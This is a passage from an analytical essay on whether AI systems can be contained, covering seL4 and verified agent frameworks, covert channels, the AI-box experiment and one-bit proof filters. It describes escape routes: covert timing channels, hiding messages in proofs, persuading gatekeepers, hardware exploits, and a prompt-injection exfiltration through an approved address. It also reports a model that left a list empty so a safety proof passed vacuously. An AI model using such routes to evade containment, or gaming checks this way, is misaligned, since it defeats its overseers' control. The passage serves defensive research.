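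The theorem therefore does not rule out a perfect sandbox in the narrowest sense, which is one that lets no unauthorised effect cross the boundary. A sandbox can check each request against a list of permissions without working out whether the request will lead to harm. The theorem also does not rule out a sandbox that prevents all harm, because a sandbox that blocks everything does that.

The theorem bears on the most demanding reading of "perfect sandbox", which also requires the AI to stay as useful as it would be outside. Alfonseca and colleagues similarly require, in their definition, that harmless programs be allowed to run. Even on this reading, the theorem rules out only a general procedure that is right in every case for a system able to run any program. It leaves open whether someone could build a perfect sandbox for one particular AI doing a limited range of work.

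### Real computers have finite memory

Turing's proof also requires unlimited memory, which no real computer has. A computer with n bits of memory can be in at most 2ⁿ different states. If it receives no new input and returns to a state it has been in before, it will repeat the same steps forever. After 2ⁿ steps, it must therefore have stopped or begun to repeat itself, so the halting problem is decidable for such a machine.

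This is of little practical use because even a small memory has an enormous number of possible states. A memory of 300 bits, about enough to store 37 letters, has roughly 2 × 10⁹⁰, far more than there are atoms in the observable universe. Melo and colleagues note that testing a model on every possible input of L bits means running 2ᴸ tests. They suggest that designers deliberately limit the number of cases to something like 2⁸⁰, which is still enormous but far smaller than the 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ states of a one-million-bit memory.

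Gumbau Mezquita argues that finite memory does not make verification feasible. For a single finite system, the question is decidable but PSPACE-hard in the worst case, meaning at least as hard as every problem a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory and no limit on time. Most computer scientists believe some of these problems take impossibly long to solve. For all finite systems together, the question is undecidable again, by a theorem Boris Trakhtenbrot published in 1950. Gumbau Mezquita thinks that verifying an AI that can rewrite itself requires a guarantee for all finite systems, because its next version could be any of them.

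This requirement seems too strong for a sandbox. An AI can rewrite its own code, but it can't add memory chips to the computer it runs on, and if it had moved to a bigger computer, it would already have escaped. The result for a single system is more relevant, and it leaves verification possible in principle but infeasible by brute force.

Gumbau Mezquita also proves that no algorithm can tell in general whether a system that is safe now will still be safe after it next changes itself. The proof applies Rice's theorem to the property of staying safe. This is a serious problem for anyone who relies on the AI's own good behaviour, because they would have to stop the system after each change and check it again. It matters less for a boundary outside the AI, because that boundary stays the same when the AI rewrites itself.

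*AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) lists several similar obstacles that researchers have found in the neural networks modern AI uses. Checking even simple properties of a common kind of neural network is "NP-complete", which means that no known method is fast in every case. Checking an idealised version of the transformer, the design behind today's language models, is harder still. Großmann stresses that these results describe the worst case and that some restricted systems may be easy to check.

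### Someone has to judge the outputs

The best reply open to Alfonseca and colleagues is to accept all of this and argue that the problem arises when people use the AI's output. A sandbox can limit a program's effects without any analysis of that program, but a person who uses the program's output has to know whether using it is safe. Suppose the AI writes new control software for a power station. Before installing it, the engineers want to know whether running it will harm anyone. Harm was supposed to compute the answer to this question, and here the AI has chosen the program to be checked. The engineers can still refuse any software that comes without a proof of safety, but they may then be giving up software they need.

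If the output is a page of advice, the obstacle is defining what would make the advice harmful. The halting problem no longer matters, because the page is finite and anyone can read to the end. Melo and colleagues describe a filter that replaces every output a judge rejects with a harmless dummy. Its design guarantees that it works for any model that always halts, but they acknowledge that the main difficulty is defining the judge.

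A judge may also need facts that nobody has yet. Großmann gives the example of an AI that helps a drug company improve how a protein binds to its target. The work looks harmless, but it could become dangerous if a new disease turned out to use a closely related mechanism. Großmann also reports a proof by Ball and colleagues that, in some settings, filtering a language model's outputs is computationally infeasible.

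The rejoinder shows that people still need to judge a sandboxed AI's output if they want to use it, but not that they can never judge it well. For example, if an AI claims to have found the factors of a large number, anyone can check by multiplying them.

### The wider case that nobody can control AI

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who co-wrote the containment surveys of 2016 and 2017, has remarked that the proof by Alfonseca and colleagues covers only arbitrary programs. But in *On Controllability of AI* (2020), he argues on other grounds for an even more pessimistic conclusion, that nobody can fully control advanced AI. Computer scientists normally find out whether a problem is solvable before they put resources into it, and he found no proof or even rigorous argument that the control problem is solvable.

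He defines that problem as how humanity can remain safely in control while benefiting from a superior form of intelligence. This is close to the most demanding reading of a perfect sandbox, because it includes the benefit as well as the safety. He concentrates on the hardest case, a superintelligence that keeps improving itself, because he argues that a solution there would also work for weaker systems. He concludes that people can make AI safer but never completely safe. He thinks even a small chance of failure is too much when failure could mean human extinction.

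A method that could control a self-improving superintelligence could presumably control a weaker system, but weaker systems might still be controllable even if no method can control a superintelligence. Yampolskiy himself says that people can fully verify a simple program that plays noughts and crosses. The lack of a proof that control is possible also doesn't prove that it is impossible. Yampolskiy quotes the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky's warning that people should study a challenge in detail before they declare it impossible.

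The AI researcher Stuart Russell, whom Fox quotes, is more hopeful. If we had to control a highly intelligent machine that we knew nothing about, "we would be toast", but people decide which machines to build, so they can choose ones they can understand. Yampolskiy thinks this advantage is shrinking as AI research develops, and Fox calls many modern systems black boxes. Developers train a large neural network rather than writing it line by line, so they can't easily follow Melo and colleagues' recommendation to assemble a system from parts with known properties. For now, people who want to contain such a network have to treat it much like the arbitrary program in the proof, and rely on limits that hold whatever it does.

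## Can a boundary be proved to hold whatever the AI does?

Testing shows only that a boundary held against the attacks the testers tried, and a capable AI may try others. Formal verification proves mathematically that a program obeys a rule in every possible case.

Engineers write a specification, which states in a precise logical language what the program may do. They also need a model of the program, which describes in the same language what the code does at each step. They then prove that the model can do nothing the specification forbids. For a cash machine, the specification might require that no balance ever falls below zero. The proof would cover every sequence of button presses, including ones no customer has ever entered.

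Such proofs are long, so a computer checks each step. People are good at creating proofs and computers are very good at checking them, according to the seL4 Foundation's *What the Proofs Assume*. The halting problem doesn't prevent such a proof, because the engineers need to prove something about only one program.

### A kernel with a proof

On 29 July 2009, researchers in Australia completed the first machine-checked proof of an operating-system kernel's code. The kernel, seL4, is a microkernel, which leaves file systems, networking and most other services to ordinary programs. According to Heiser's *seL4* (2026), it has 10,000 to 12,000 lines of code, while mainstream operating systems have tens of millions. Its small size made the proof feasible, because the effort grows roughly with the square of the specification's size. Even so, the first proof took 11 person-years and 200,000 lines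 of proof text for 8,500 lines of code.

That proof established functional correctness, meaning that the code does what its specification says in every case. According to the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Proofs*, the proof also rules out whole classes of common programming errors, such as buffer overflows, in which a program writes past the end of the space reserved for some data.

But correct code can still follow a bad specification. The researchers therefore also proved that seL4 can enforce three security properties:

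- Confidentiality: a program can't learn information it has no permission to see.
- Integrity: a program can't change what it has no permission to change.
- Availability: a program can't use up resources that belong to another.

The kernel does this with unforgeable tokens. Each token gives its holder access to one object, such as a piece of memory or a channel to another program, and a program without the token can't use the object. (Operating-system researchers call these tokens "capabilities", which has nothing to do with how capable an AI is.)

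For two types of processor, the researchers also proved that the compiled code matches the original, as Trustworthy Systems' *The seL4 verification project* describes. That proof removes the need to trust the compiler, the large program that translates the code into processor instructions.

The proofs assume nothing about the programs that run on the kernel, except for drivers for certain devices. The kernel handles a program's requests by the same rules even if the program is badly written, malicious or controlled by an AI. In 2021 the US defence research agency DARPA invited hackers at a conference to take over a drone that ran on seL4, and none succeeded.

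The proofs now cover more versions of the kernel. In June 2026, Proofcraft, a company founded by leaders of the verification work, proved the functional correctness of a version for RISC-V processors that can limit how much processor time each program uses. In August it completed the confidentiality proof for 64-bit Arm processors (Proofcraft, 2026). All the proofs still apply only to a kernel running on a single processor core. Work on a version with a separate copy of the kernel on each core is in progress.

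### What the kernel proofs take for granted

After a proof, people still have to trust its assumptions. The seL4 proofs assume that about 340 lines of hand-written processor instructions and 1,200 lines of start-up code are correct. They also assume that the hardware works as documented, and that devices able to write to memory without going through the processor do not overwrite the kernel. Engineers therefore have to verify the drivers for such devices too.

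Some of these assumptions have turned out to be false. The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Version 16.0.0 Release* (2026) lists two flaws that affected verified versions of the kernel. One allowed a program with enough permissions to crash the whole system, and the other could corrupt a stored value belonging to another program. Both were in low-level operations that the proofs assume to be correct. A third flaw could give an attacker full control of the kernel, but only in unverified versions for x86 processors. For a later release, the developers audited code that the proofs do not cover, and the foundation's *seL4 News* credits Anthropic with reporting some of the problems. None of these flaws contradicted the proofs.

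The confidentiality proof also leaves out timing. Programs that take turns on a processor share its caches, which are small, fast memories that hold recently used data. One program can therefore signal to another by affecting how quickly the other runs. The seL4 Foundation acknowledges that the proof's hardware model does not capture every such channel.

*Two interfaces for seL4 kernel verification* (Sison, 2026) describes an attempt to close this gap. To prevent timing leaks, the kernel has to give each program its own part of the shared hardware, or clear the hardware and wait for a fixed time before the next program runs. Earlier tests found that x86 and Arm processors lacked instructions for clearing some of this hardware, so no kernel could close every timing channel on them. Researchers have since added the missing features to an experimental RISC-V processor, and Sison's group is working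 on a proof that seL4 prevents timing leaks on such hardware.

Sison also points out that programmers rely on the English descriptions in seL4's manual, but nobody has yet fully proved that the formal specification matches them. Sison's group has nearly finished such proofs for a few important cases.

In theory, researchers could eliminate all the specific assumptions on the Foundation's list, and they have already eliminated some of them separately. But the Foundation accepts that some assumptions about the physical world will always remain. If a cosmic ray flips a bit in memory, for example, the proof no longer applies.

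### An AI that may request anything

A kernel can control which memory and channels a program uses, but it has no rules about an agent's tools. Those rules belong in the agent framework, the software that receives the model's requests and carries them out. Moon and Varshney set out to verify this layer, which they call the containment layer.

In this approach, the AI can affect the world only by choosing a typed action, which is a request in a fixed format, such as "read a file" with the file's location filled in. The type defines every possible action, so if it includes no action for sending email, the AI cannot ask to send email.

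Moon and Varshney wrote their proof in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in proof checker. They declared the AI as a procedure with no contents, so nothing in the code limits what it returns, and the proof has to work for every value of the action type. Computer scientists call this "havoc" semantics. The proof makes no assumption about how developers trained the AI, what it wants or how intelligent it is.

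*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by security researchers from Google and several other institutions, also argues that designers should treat the model as untrusted and check every action before it happens. Moon and Varshney add a proof that the check works.

Their example is PocketFlow, an existing minimalist framework for building agents. An agent in PocketFlow is a set of steps joined by labelled arrows, and the framework follows the arrow whose label matches the latest action. Moon and Varshney verified the loop that does this, for four kinds of action and three rules:

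- The agent may read files only inside a chosen folder, its workspace.
- It may call only tools on an approved list.
- It may not exceed a set number of steps.

Suppose the workspace contains meeting notes and the AI requests the user's tax return from another folder. The AI can make this request because it has the right format, but the framework refuses it because the folder is outside the workspace. Moon and Varshney model a refusal as an event with no effect, so the theorem covers what the framework does, not just what it records.

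### The theorem

Moon and Varshney describe both the specification and the framework as labelled transition systems. Such a system has a set of states, a starting state, a set of actions A and a set of boundary events (effects that cross the boundary). In state s, an action a may produce an event e and lead to a new state s′. At least one such step must be possible for every state and action, so the system always has a response.

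A policy Π(s, a, e, s′) is true if the rules allow a step and false otherwise. It can refer to the action a, its effect e, and the states before and after the step, s and s′, but not to what the AI was thinking or whether its words are true.

Let M be the abstract specification and I the model of the implementation, with policies Π_M and Π_I. Both use the same set of actions. The implementation is a *boundary-event refinement* of the specification if there is a relation R that pairs states of M with states of I, and a relation Q that pairs their events, such that:

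- **R1.** The two starting states are paired.
- **R2.** Suppose the current states of M and I are paired, and I can take a step on action a. Then M can also take a step on action a, the two steps produce paired events, and the new states are paired as well.
- **R3.** For every two steps matched in this way, if M's step satisfies Π_M, then I's step satisfies Π_I.

In the tax return example, the implementation refuses the request and counts a step. R2 requires that the specification be able to respond to the same request with a matching refusal and end in a matching state.

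The soundness theorem has two assumptions:

- **A1.** Whatever sequence of actions the specification M receives, every step it takes satisfies Π_M.
- **A2.** The implementation I is a boundary-event refinement of M.

It concludes that every step of the implementation satisfies Π_I, whatever AI chooses the actions.

To prove this, take any AI and any run of the implementation. By R1, the implementation and the specification start in paired states. By R2, each step of the implementation has a matching step of the specification on the same action, so one can build a parallel run of the specification step by step. This run uses only actions from A, so by A1 every step in it satisfies Π_M. By R3, every step of the implementation then satisfies Π_I.

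The proof is short because most of the work is in proving A1 and A2, which engineers have to do for each framework. Dafny checks their proofs. The AI can be any function that takes the history so far and returns an action. This includes strategies that rely on deception over thousands of steps, and even strategies that no computer could calculate.

A corollary extends the result to the system people run. Every effect of that system on the outside world obeys the policy if each one corresponds to an event in the implementation's model. Moon and Varshney call this condition effect exclusivity, and the theorem does not prove it.

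The trusted base therefore includes the policy, the relations that connect the two descriptions, the Dafny checker and compiler, and a small piece of code that turns the AI's output into typed actions. It also includes the assumption of effect exclusivity. It does not include the AI, its training or its instructions.

### What the verification achieved

Dafny accepted the proofs for two PocketFlow agents, one that reads files and one that searches documents to answer questions. Checking each route through an agent took between 1.2 and 2.5 seconds. As far as Moon and Varshney know, nobody had formally verified an agent framework in this way before. They compiled the verified code into Python, the language PocketFlow runs in. When they tested it with both permitted and forbidden actions, only the permitted ones had any effect.

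Language models wrote the specifications and proofs. In Moon and Varshney's seven-stage process, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 explored the code and Claude Opus 4.7 did most of the reasoning. Dafny reduces the risk of using models for this because it rejects invalid proofs no matter who wrote them, but it can't check whether a specification describes what people want.

Moon and Varshney withheld the code from the model while it wrote the safety rules, because a model with access to the code might describe what the code already did and call that the rule. They also tested each specification by weakening the proof and by planting a plausible error in it. Dafny had to reject both altered versions.

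These precautions were not enough on their own. For comparison, Moon and Varshney also ran the process with the code visible. One agent searched documents, so its rules needed to restrict which documents it read, but the template for the rules had a list for tool calls and none for documents read. The model with access to the code identified this mismatch and left the list of tool calls empty. With no calls recorded, the rule that every recorded call must be on the approved list was automatically true, and the proof did not restrict which documents the agent could read. Dafny still accepted the proof, and the specification passed all the tests. The model without access to the code used the list of tool calls to stand for documents read, so its rule did restrict them.

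### Why a more capable AI gains nothing at this boundary

The set of possible actions depends only on the framework's code, so it is the same for a weak model and a superintelligence. The proof covers every sequence of these actions, including any cleverer sequence a more capable AI might choose.

Only a proof about the boundary covers every action the AI could take. Moon and Varshney rank safeguards by the cases their guarantees cover. Tests cover the inputs someone tried. Safety training covers, at best, the kinds of situation its developers assumed, and bad behaviour that researchers deliberately planted in models has survived it. Moon and Varshney group ordinary sandboxes with tests, because engineers audit them but do not prove them correct.

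If the assumptions are true, the probability that an AI reads a file outside its workspace through PocketFlow is zero, however capable the AI is. So at least one kind of risk doesn't have to grow with capability. This counts against the necessity version of the co-scaling claim, according to which risk must grow with capability whatever the safeguards.

A defender of the claim can reply that it concerns total risk. An AI that can't read the tax return might still do harm through an action the policy allows, or by exploiting a flaw in the software beneath the framework. The theorem covers neither risk, so it doesn't refute the claim. But the defender has to argue that these other risks must grow, and can't rely on the idea that a clever enough AI gets past any barrier.

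Moon and Varshney argue that their remaining assumption does not weaken with capability either, because it concerns ordinary code rather than the AI. They are right that whether the boundary has a gap doesn't depend on the AI inside it. But a stronger model might quickly find a gap that a weak one would miss for years, so the risk from an unproved assumption can grow with capability. Proving more of the trusted base reduces this part of the risk.

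### Routes around the interface

An agent that can reach the network or the disk directly can bypass the containment layer. Moon and Varshney therefore recommend running a verified framework inside an ordinary sandbox that blocks direct access. But ordinary sandboxes have flaws too. In April 2026, researchers disclosed Copy Fail, a flaw in the kernel of Linux, the operating system on which many sandboxes run. It could give an ordinary program full control of the machine and had gone unnoticed for nearly ten years.

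Engineers can close much of this gap. They have proved the seL4 kernel correct and are extending the proofs to larger systems. Heiser expects LionsOS, an operating system built on seL4, to be fully verified in 2027. The company Neutrality is building a verified hypervisor on seL4 to keep different cloud customers' programs apart. Both projects reduce the amount of unproved software that a container for a modern AI agent would need, though neither is a ready-made container.

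Proving each part does not automatically prove the whole. In the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Summit 2026 Abstracts* (2026), the former White House cyber official Anjana Rajan warns that "local correctness does not translate to system reliability". A verified kernel and a verified framework could still leave an unprotected route between them if each proof assumed the other covered it. Engineers can fix this too by proving that each part's guarantees meet the next part's assumptions, as the researchers did when they linked seL4's code to its compiled form.

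The breadth of the interface is a harder problem. PocketFlow's interface has four kinds of action, and a larger framework may need dozens, which means more cases to prove. More seriously, some agents need an action that lets them do almost anything, such as running a command of their choice. Moon and Varshney acknowledge that the guarantee is then only as strong as the limits on that one action. A proof can still show that the command is confined, for example to one virtual machine, but it can't list in advance everything the agent might do there. Better verification methods will not remove this limit as long as people want agents that can write and run programs.

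### Faults in the hardware

The framework's proof also depends on everything beneath it, including the Python software that runs the compiled code, the operating system and the processor. Researchers can verify more of these layers, but the lowest one is a physical object, and no proof can guarantee that it matches its description.

Only some hardware faults matter for the co-scaling claim. Cosmic rays will always be a risk, but that risk need not grow as the AI becomes more intelligent. Software can trigger other hardware faults. Heiser mentions Rowhammer, a weakness in some memory chips that makes stored data change under unusually heavy use. A capable AI might find such a fault and use it deliberately. Better chips can remove the known faults of this kind, but nobody can prove that a physical chip has no unknown ones.

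### Rules that do not say what people mean

A proof shows that software follows its policy, but the policy may be wrong. For example, people want the agent to stay inside a folder, but PocketFlow's formal rule requires only that each file's location begin with the folder's name. The rule achieves what people want only if the operating system, which the proof does not cover, always interprets such a location as inside the folder.

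Engineers could write a better rule for this case and prove that the software follows it. They could also add a check for rules that are true only because a list is empty, as Moon and Varshney recommend. But each improvement replaces one formal rule with another, and Heiser argues that nobody can prove that a specification has every property people expect of it, because their expectations are informal. This limit is permanent, but it matters less for rules that are hard to misunderstand, such as "never use the network", than for vague ones, such as "share documents only with the right people".

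Permissions are harder to choose for agents than for most software. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* compares agents with phone apps, whose developers can choose permissions in advance because each app does a fixed job. An agent's job may arrive as a sentence from the user and change along the way, so a person or program must translate ordinary language into precise permissions each time. The paper calls for formal checks on this translation too, but says it is still an open problem to verify that a policy captures what people intended. A proof that Claude Cowork's sandbox followed its list of approved addresses would not have stopped the agent from sending out a user's documents.

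### Words that do harm

Moon and Varshney deliberately exclude truthfulness, deception and manipulation from their framework. Their policies can cover which tool the AI used and which file it read, but not whether its summary of the file is honest. Proving more about the framework would not change this, because the same permitted action can produce an honest summary or a misleading one. An agent in PocketFlow could read only the permitted files, call only approved tools, stop on time and still tell a doctor to prescribe the wrong dose.

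Other methods can provide some evidence about content. Moon and Varshney mention BEAVER, which calculates reliable bounds on how likely a model is to break certain precise rules, such as a ban on leaking personal details. They suggest combining such bounds with their own guarantee. But each bound applies to one model and an assumed range of inputs, so it doesn't carry over to a more capable successor.

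## Can anything useful leave a sealed system without risk?

A boundary can stop an agent from opening the wrong file, but the agent's answers still have to cross it to be useful. Lampson (1973) studied a version of this problem in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*. He asked how a customer could run someone else's program on private data without the program passing the data to that person.

Suppose a program calculates a customer's income tax. Even if it can read only the records the customer gives it, it can still get the tax wrong or leak the records. A wrong result at least gives the customer evidence for a complaint, while a leak usually leaves no sign. Lampson called preventing such leaks the confinement problem. A solution must stop every program from leaking, even if some programs no longer work as a result, so it would be a perfect sandbox only in the narrowest sense.

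### Leaks that nobody designed

The program might leak the records through storage, either by saving them in a file its owner can read or by keeping them in memory until the owner next uses the program. Lampson thought an operating system could block these leaks fairly easily once its designers had found every kind of storage involved. A program can also hide information in something it has to send anyway, such as the bill for its services. Restricting the form of the bill reduces this leak to a few bits or tens of bits, where one bit answers one yes-or-no question, but eliminating the leak is harder.

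Covert channels, such as the timing channels that seL4's confidentiality proof leaves out, are the hardest to find and close. A program's speed can reveal something about another program on the same computer, just as a drop in water pressure in the shower can reveal that another tap is running. Other activity on the computer blurs the signal, but Lampson pointed out that a message can still get through reliably, if slowly, as long as one program has any effect on the other's speed.

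Millen (1987) describes models in which information flows from one user to another if the second can infer something about the first's inputs from outputs the second is allowed to see. By this definition, information can leak even when every permission is correct, because users don't need permission to notice that a computer is slow.

A program that never called any other program, including the operating system, could not leak, but Lampson found this restriction "quite impractical". Lampson's alternative was to let the customer determine everything the program puts into its channels. For example, the customer could work out the bill from a published price list, and the operating system could slow the program down or add pointless disk activity so that its speed revealed nothing. This can take a lot of resources, so Lampson also suggested a less demanding option for customers who can accept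 some leakage: limiting how much information the covert channels can carry.

### Why engineers limit the rate

Security practice largely settled for limiting the rate of covert channels instead of eliminating them. The US Department of Defense (1985) included *A Guideline on Covert Channels* in its standard for trusted computer systems, known as the Orange Book. The guideline treats anything above 100 bits per second as a high rate, because many computer terminals of the time ran at about that speed. It accepts channels below one bit per second in most settings, and recommends that systems be able to record the use of any channel faster than one bit in ten seconds. It doesn't require eliminating every channel, because slowing a channel below a certain rate often slows the computer for legitimate users too.

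Whether a limit on the leak rate protects a secret depends on the secret's size. At one bit per second, a 256-bit encryption key leaks in a little over four minutes. The weights of a large AI model (the numbers that training produces) might occupy about a terabyte, or eight trillion bits, which would take about 250,000 years to leak. The same limit would therefore stop an AI from copying itself out through the channel, but it wouldn't protect the key.

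Proctor and Neumann (1992) objected in *Architectural Implications of Covert Channels* that a low rate only postpones a leak. A channel carrying a millionth of a bit per second can still deliver the answer to a yes-or-no question in almost twelve days. They accepted slow channels where the information would no longer be secret by the time it got out, but thought most installations should avoid covert channels altogether. They also criticised developers for tolerating channels they couldn't close, as if a channel too hard to close must also be too hard to exploit.

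Proctor and Neumann proposed sharing less hardware between levels of secrecy. Computers with no electronic connection have no covert channels between them, but staff then have to carry data from one to another, which is slow and leads to mistakes. The proposed design therefore gives each level its own processors and shares only specially designed disk drives and network units.

The capacity of a channel is the most that any sender can get through it, so even a highly capable AI can't exceed a limit that engineers have measured correctly. But it might find a channel they never measured. Lampson doubted that anyone could rigorously identify every channel in even a moderately complex system. The AI would also need someone or something outside to receive the signal, such as another AI agent in a neighbouring sandbox.

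Lampson's problem differs from AI containment because the tax program's customer already knows the records, so returning the result to the customer leaks nothing. If the AI itself may be dangerous, the customer is one of the people at risk. Letting the customer decide the program's output in advance doesn't help, because a customer who could specify the answer wouldn't need to ask the question.

### An approved address

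A permitted channel can carry far more data than a covert one. The program guarding the connection let Claude Cowork send a user's documents to an attacker's account because it checked only each request's destination address, which was on the approved list.

But the address offered many functions, including storing files in any customer's account, so by approving it Anthropic had also allowed the agent to send files to strangers. The company now treats each entry on the list as a "capability grant", meaning permission to use every function that the agent can reach there, though it had previously thought of the list as a filter on destinations.

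Anthropic fixed the problem by adding a check inside the virtual machine that lets a request through only if it belongs to the user's own session. The check has to be there because Anthropic's servers can't distinguish a request from Claude Cowork from one sent by any other customer's software. The fix shows that a serious risk can sometimes be removed from a permitted channel without taking away anything an honest user needs.

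Every other address on such a list needs the same work. A company that lets an agent use an email service must consider everything the service can do, and the service's owner may add functions after the company has approved it. Checking the logs afterwards may not reveal a leak. Anthropic warns that if hidden instructions trick an agent into sending data out, the log shows only a successful, authorised request.

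### The person who reads the output

One proposal for studying a very advanced AI is to build it inside a simulated world and watch from outside, so that nothing it does there can affect our world directly. According to a philosophical argument against this proposal, a completely leakproof simulation is impossible, or at least pointless, because the AI must have some effect on us to be useful or even interesting. At the very least we must observe it, and observing it lets information out. Engineers can narrow a network permission, but they have less control over what a person does after reading the AI's output.

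The next risk in the argument is persuasion. The people running the simulation can presumably give the AI more access, and the AI could offer them reasons to do so, such as the diseases it would cure. Even without a conversation, an AI that had learned human psychology from our books could behave in whatever way would make its observers let it out. The argument's conclusion is that a superintelligence that wanted to escape almost certainly would, though simulated worlds might still be worth using for earlier and weaker systems.

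An AI in a locked room is useless if nobody reads its screen, so a useful AI must affect people. But some effects are harmless, so this doesn't show that every useful output is risky. The claim that a superintelligence could persuade people to release it is a prediction about how people would behave, and it needs separate evidence.

Yudkowsky tried to provide some evidence in 2002 with a role-play, the AI-box experiment. He played the AI, another person played a gatekeeper with the power to release it, and they talked in a private text chat for at least two hours. Under the rules he wrote down afterwards, the gatekeeper has to keep talking but may refuse to release the AI for any reason. The AI wins only if the gatekeeper freely decides to let it out, so bribes with real money and tricks of wording don't count. Yudkowsky would have owed the gatekeeper $10 for losing the first game and $20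 for losing the second, but he won both. He later played three more for higher stakes, winning one and losing two.

The rules forbid both players from revealing anything except the outcome. Yudkowsky's reason is that readers of the conversation would convince themselves that the same arguments would never have worked on them. But the secrecy prevents anyone from checking why the gatekeepers gave in. Yudkowsky calls the results "strictly anecdotal evidence". In *AI Box Experiment Update #3*, another player, Tuxedage, reports losing two games after an earlier win.

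The person playing the AI won four of these eight games, which shows that some people who expect to resist can change their minds within hours. We can't use these results to estimate how often a real gatekeeper would give in, because the players were volunteers and Tuxedage chose opponents by how much they would pay. Resisting is easier in the game than in reality because the AI is only human and has little time, but harder because a real gatekeeper would have much more than $20 at stake.

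The game also gives one person sole power to release the AI, which a laboratory need not do. Yudkowsky suggested trying a committee of gatekeepers. Someone who can read the AI's output but can't release it could still do harm by following its advice. The game doesn't test this, because a gatekeeper who accepts a blueprint for a dangerous machine still wins by refusing to release the AI.

Limiting the AI to answering questions in a fixed form would reduce its influence over the reader. Babcock and colleagues thought that above some level of intelligence, people should not hold two-way conversations with an untrusted AI, and that above a higher level they should handle even its log files with great care. They discuss an earlier proposal to allow only answers to a few multiple-choice questions. With ten questions and four options each, the AI could send just over a million different messages,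 all made up of options that people wrote. It could not write a persuasive speech, though it could still choose a wrong answer.

Babcock and colleagues considered this effective but said it would severely reduce the AI's usefulness. A doctor could ask which of four known drugs suits a patient, but could not ask for a drug nobody had thought of.

### Keeping the system ignorant

Developers could also restrict what goes into the AI. A system that had never learned that people exist would find it hard to manipulate them, but it might still be able to prove theorems or solve abstract problems in physics.

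Some participants in online discussions of AI safety argue that boxing an AI would be surprisingly easy if it could not learn about people or its surroundings. They would train it only on material that reveals nothing about people. One suggested test is whether the material would have been just as likely in a universe with different physics, where creatures quite unlike us had built the AI. They would also remove its access to clocks, networks and random numbers, so that it could not learn about its surroundings by measuring them. Hardware errors would still occur occasionally, but they are random, and the argument assumes that an AI can't learn anything from random data. They argue that even a selfish company would have no reason to avoid these measures, because they need not slow the AI down.

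Removing the clock stops the AI from timing the outside world. A covert channel out of the box may remain, however, because people and programs outside can still time the AI.

Critics mostly object to the claim that the box has no drawbacks. An AI that lacks knowledge of people may do its permitted tasks as fast as before, but it can't do many other tasks at all. To design a better computer chip, it would have to know how existing factories work and which tools they use, and it would probably need to discuss the design in English. To help cure cancer, it would need to know a great deal of biology. A competitor with an unrestricted AI could do all of this work, so developers would be tempted to relax the restrictions. Defenders accept that some subjects, such as politics, are too dangerous, but hope that much of science and technology doesn't require detailed knowledge of people.

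It is also unclear how little information would be safe. Yudkowsky's short story *That Alien Message* imagines humanity receiving a message from elsewhere at one bit per second. Within five hours, readers notice that it nearly repeats itself after 16,384 bits, and they guess that it is a picture sent by beings who see four basic colours. As fiction, the story shows only what Yudkowsky thinks a clever reader could infer. But the choice and format of mathematical problems could similarly reveal something about the people who set them.

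AISI's agent worked out its operator's name partly from network settings, which shows that unintended information can get in. But that agent already knew a great deal about people and computers from its training, and a system trained only on pure mathematics would have had far less to work with. Moving today's leading language models into a stricter sandbox wouldn't achieve the same thing, because they have already learned from huge amounts of human writing. Developers would have to train a different kind of system from the start.

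### Answers that a computer can check

Formal proofs seem to avoid the problem of persuasion, because a computer can check a proof without anyone having to trust its author. In his 2010 essay *What can you do with an Unfriendly AI?*, the AI researcher Paul Christiano examined how far this would help with a brilliant and hostile AI. People could place a filter around the AI that blocks everything except a valid proof of the theorem they asked about.

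Christiano thought this filter would not be safe enough. A theorem usually has many valid proofs, and the AI could choose one that also carries a message to its readers. If a proof contains 1,000 steps that the AI can each write in two valid ways, its choices can encode 1,000 bits, enough for about 125 letters. The checker would still accept the proof because every step is correct.

A safer filter keeps the proof inside and tells people only whether the AI supplied a valid one. It reports at a fixed time, because otherwise the AI could send information by choosing when to finish. However capable the AI is, it can then send only one of two messages, and people can prepare for both. If the checker is correct, a "yes" means that the theorem has been proved, but a "no" means much less, since the AI may be withholding a proof.

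Christiano then looked for a way to recover the whole proof from one-bit answers. People would ask a series of separate AIs whether they could find a proof of a given length, then whether they could find one that begins with a 0, and so on. The answers would spell out the shortest proof, or the first in order if several had that length. If all the AIs answered honestly, none would have chosen the proof, so none could have hidden a message in it. To keep them honest, people would destroy any AI that failed to produce a proof and release the others into a place where they could do no harm.

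Readers objected that the AIs might cooperate even without communicating, each denying that it had a proof unless the proof contained a message useful to them all. Christiano replied that this would not happen if each AI cared enough about its own reward, but he later added a note to the essay saying "This scheme doesn't work at all." The one-bit verdict on a single theorem survives this objection, because no AI can make a correct checker accept an invalid proof.

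Encryption might provide another kind of filter. Fully homomorphic encryption (FHE) lets a computer work on data without decrypting it. *FHE Can't Save Us* describes how developers could train and test a model in encrypted form, decrypt it only if it passed a safety check, and otherwise delete it and learn only that it had failed. But developers would still need a safety check that works. The encryption also makes computing 1,000 to 1,000,000 times as expensive, so a training run that normally costs $100 million would cost at least $100 billion.

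Even the one-bit verdict depends on the checker, which has to read whatever the AI gives it. Babcock and colleagues warned that an AI asked for images could use them to exploit flaws in the software that processes them, and a flawed proof checker could be attacked in the same way. The checker and the computer it runs on therefore belong to the trusted base. People also have to check that the theorem's formal statement matches the question they meant to ask.

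Other outputs pass a mechanical test but are still dangerous. Christiano describes a program that correctly predicts how galaxies move but is also a destructive AI. The test covers only its predictions, not what else it might do when someone runs it. Even an answer the AI had no part in choosing could be harmful if most solutions to the problem were harmful.

Much of what people want from AI, such as medical advice, has no mechanical test, so people still have to judge it. The one-bit filter works best in mathematics, where it is useful to someone who only needs to know that a theorem is true. A mathematician who wants to understand why it is true has to read the proof, along with anything the AI has hidden in it.

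## How much usefulness does strong containment cost?

Containers less drastic than the one-bit filter also sacrifice some usefulness, because a container that screens out illegitimate actions can block a legitimate one by mistake. *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian, 2026) proves that in some cases even the best screening can't avoid such mistakes.

### When a good request and a bad one look the same

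Suppose an AI agent handles a company's expenses. Someone emails it to request a refund for a trip, saying the head of department has approved the payment. The agent should pay if the approval is real and refuse if an attacker made it up, but the email is the same in both cases and the agent can't check.

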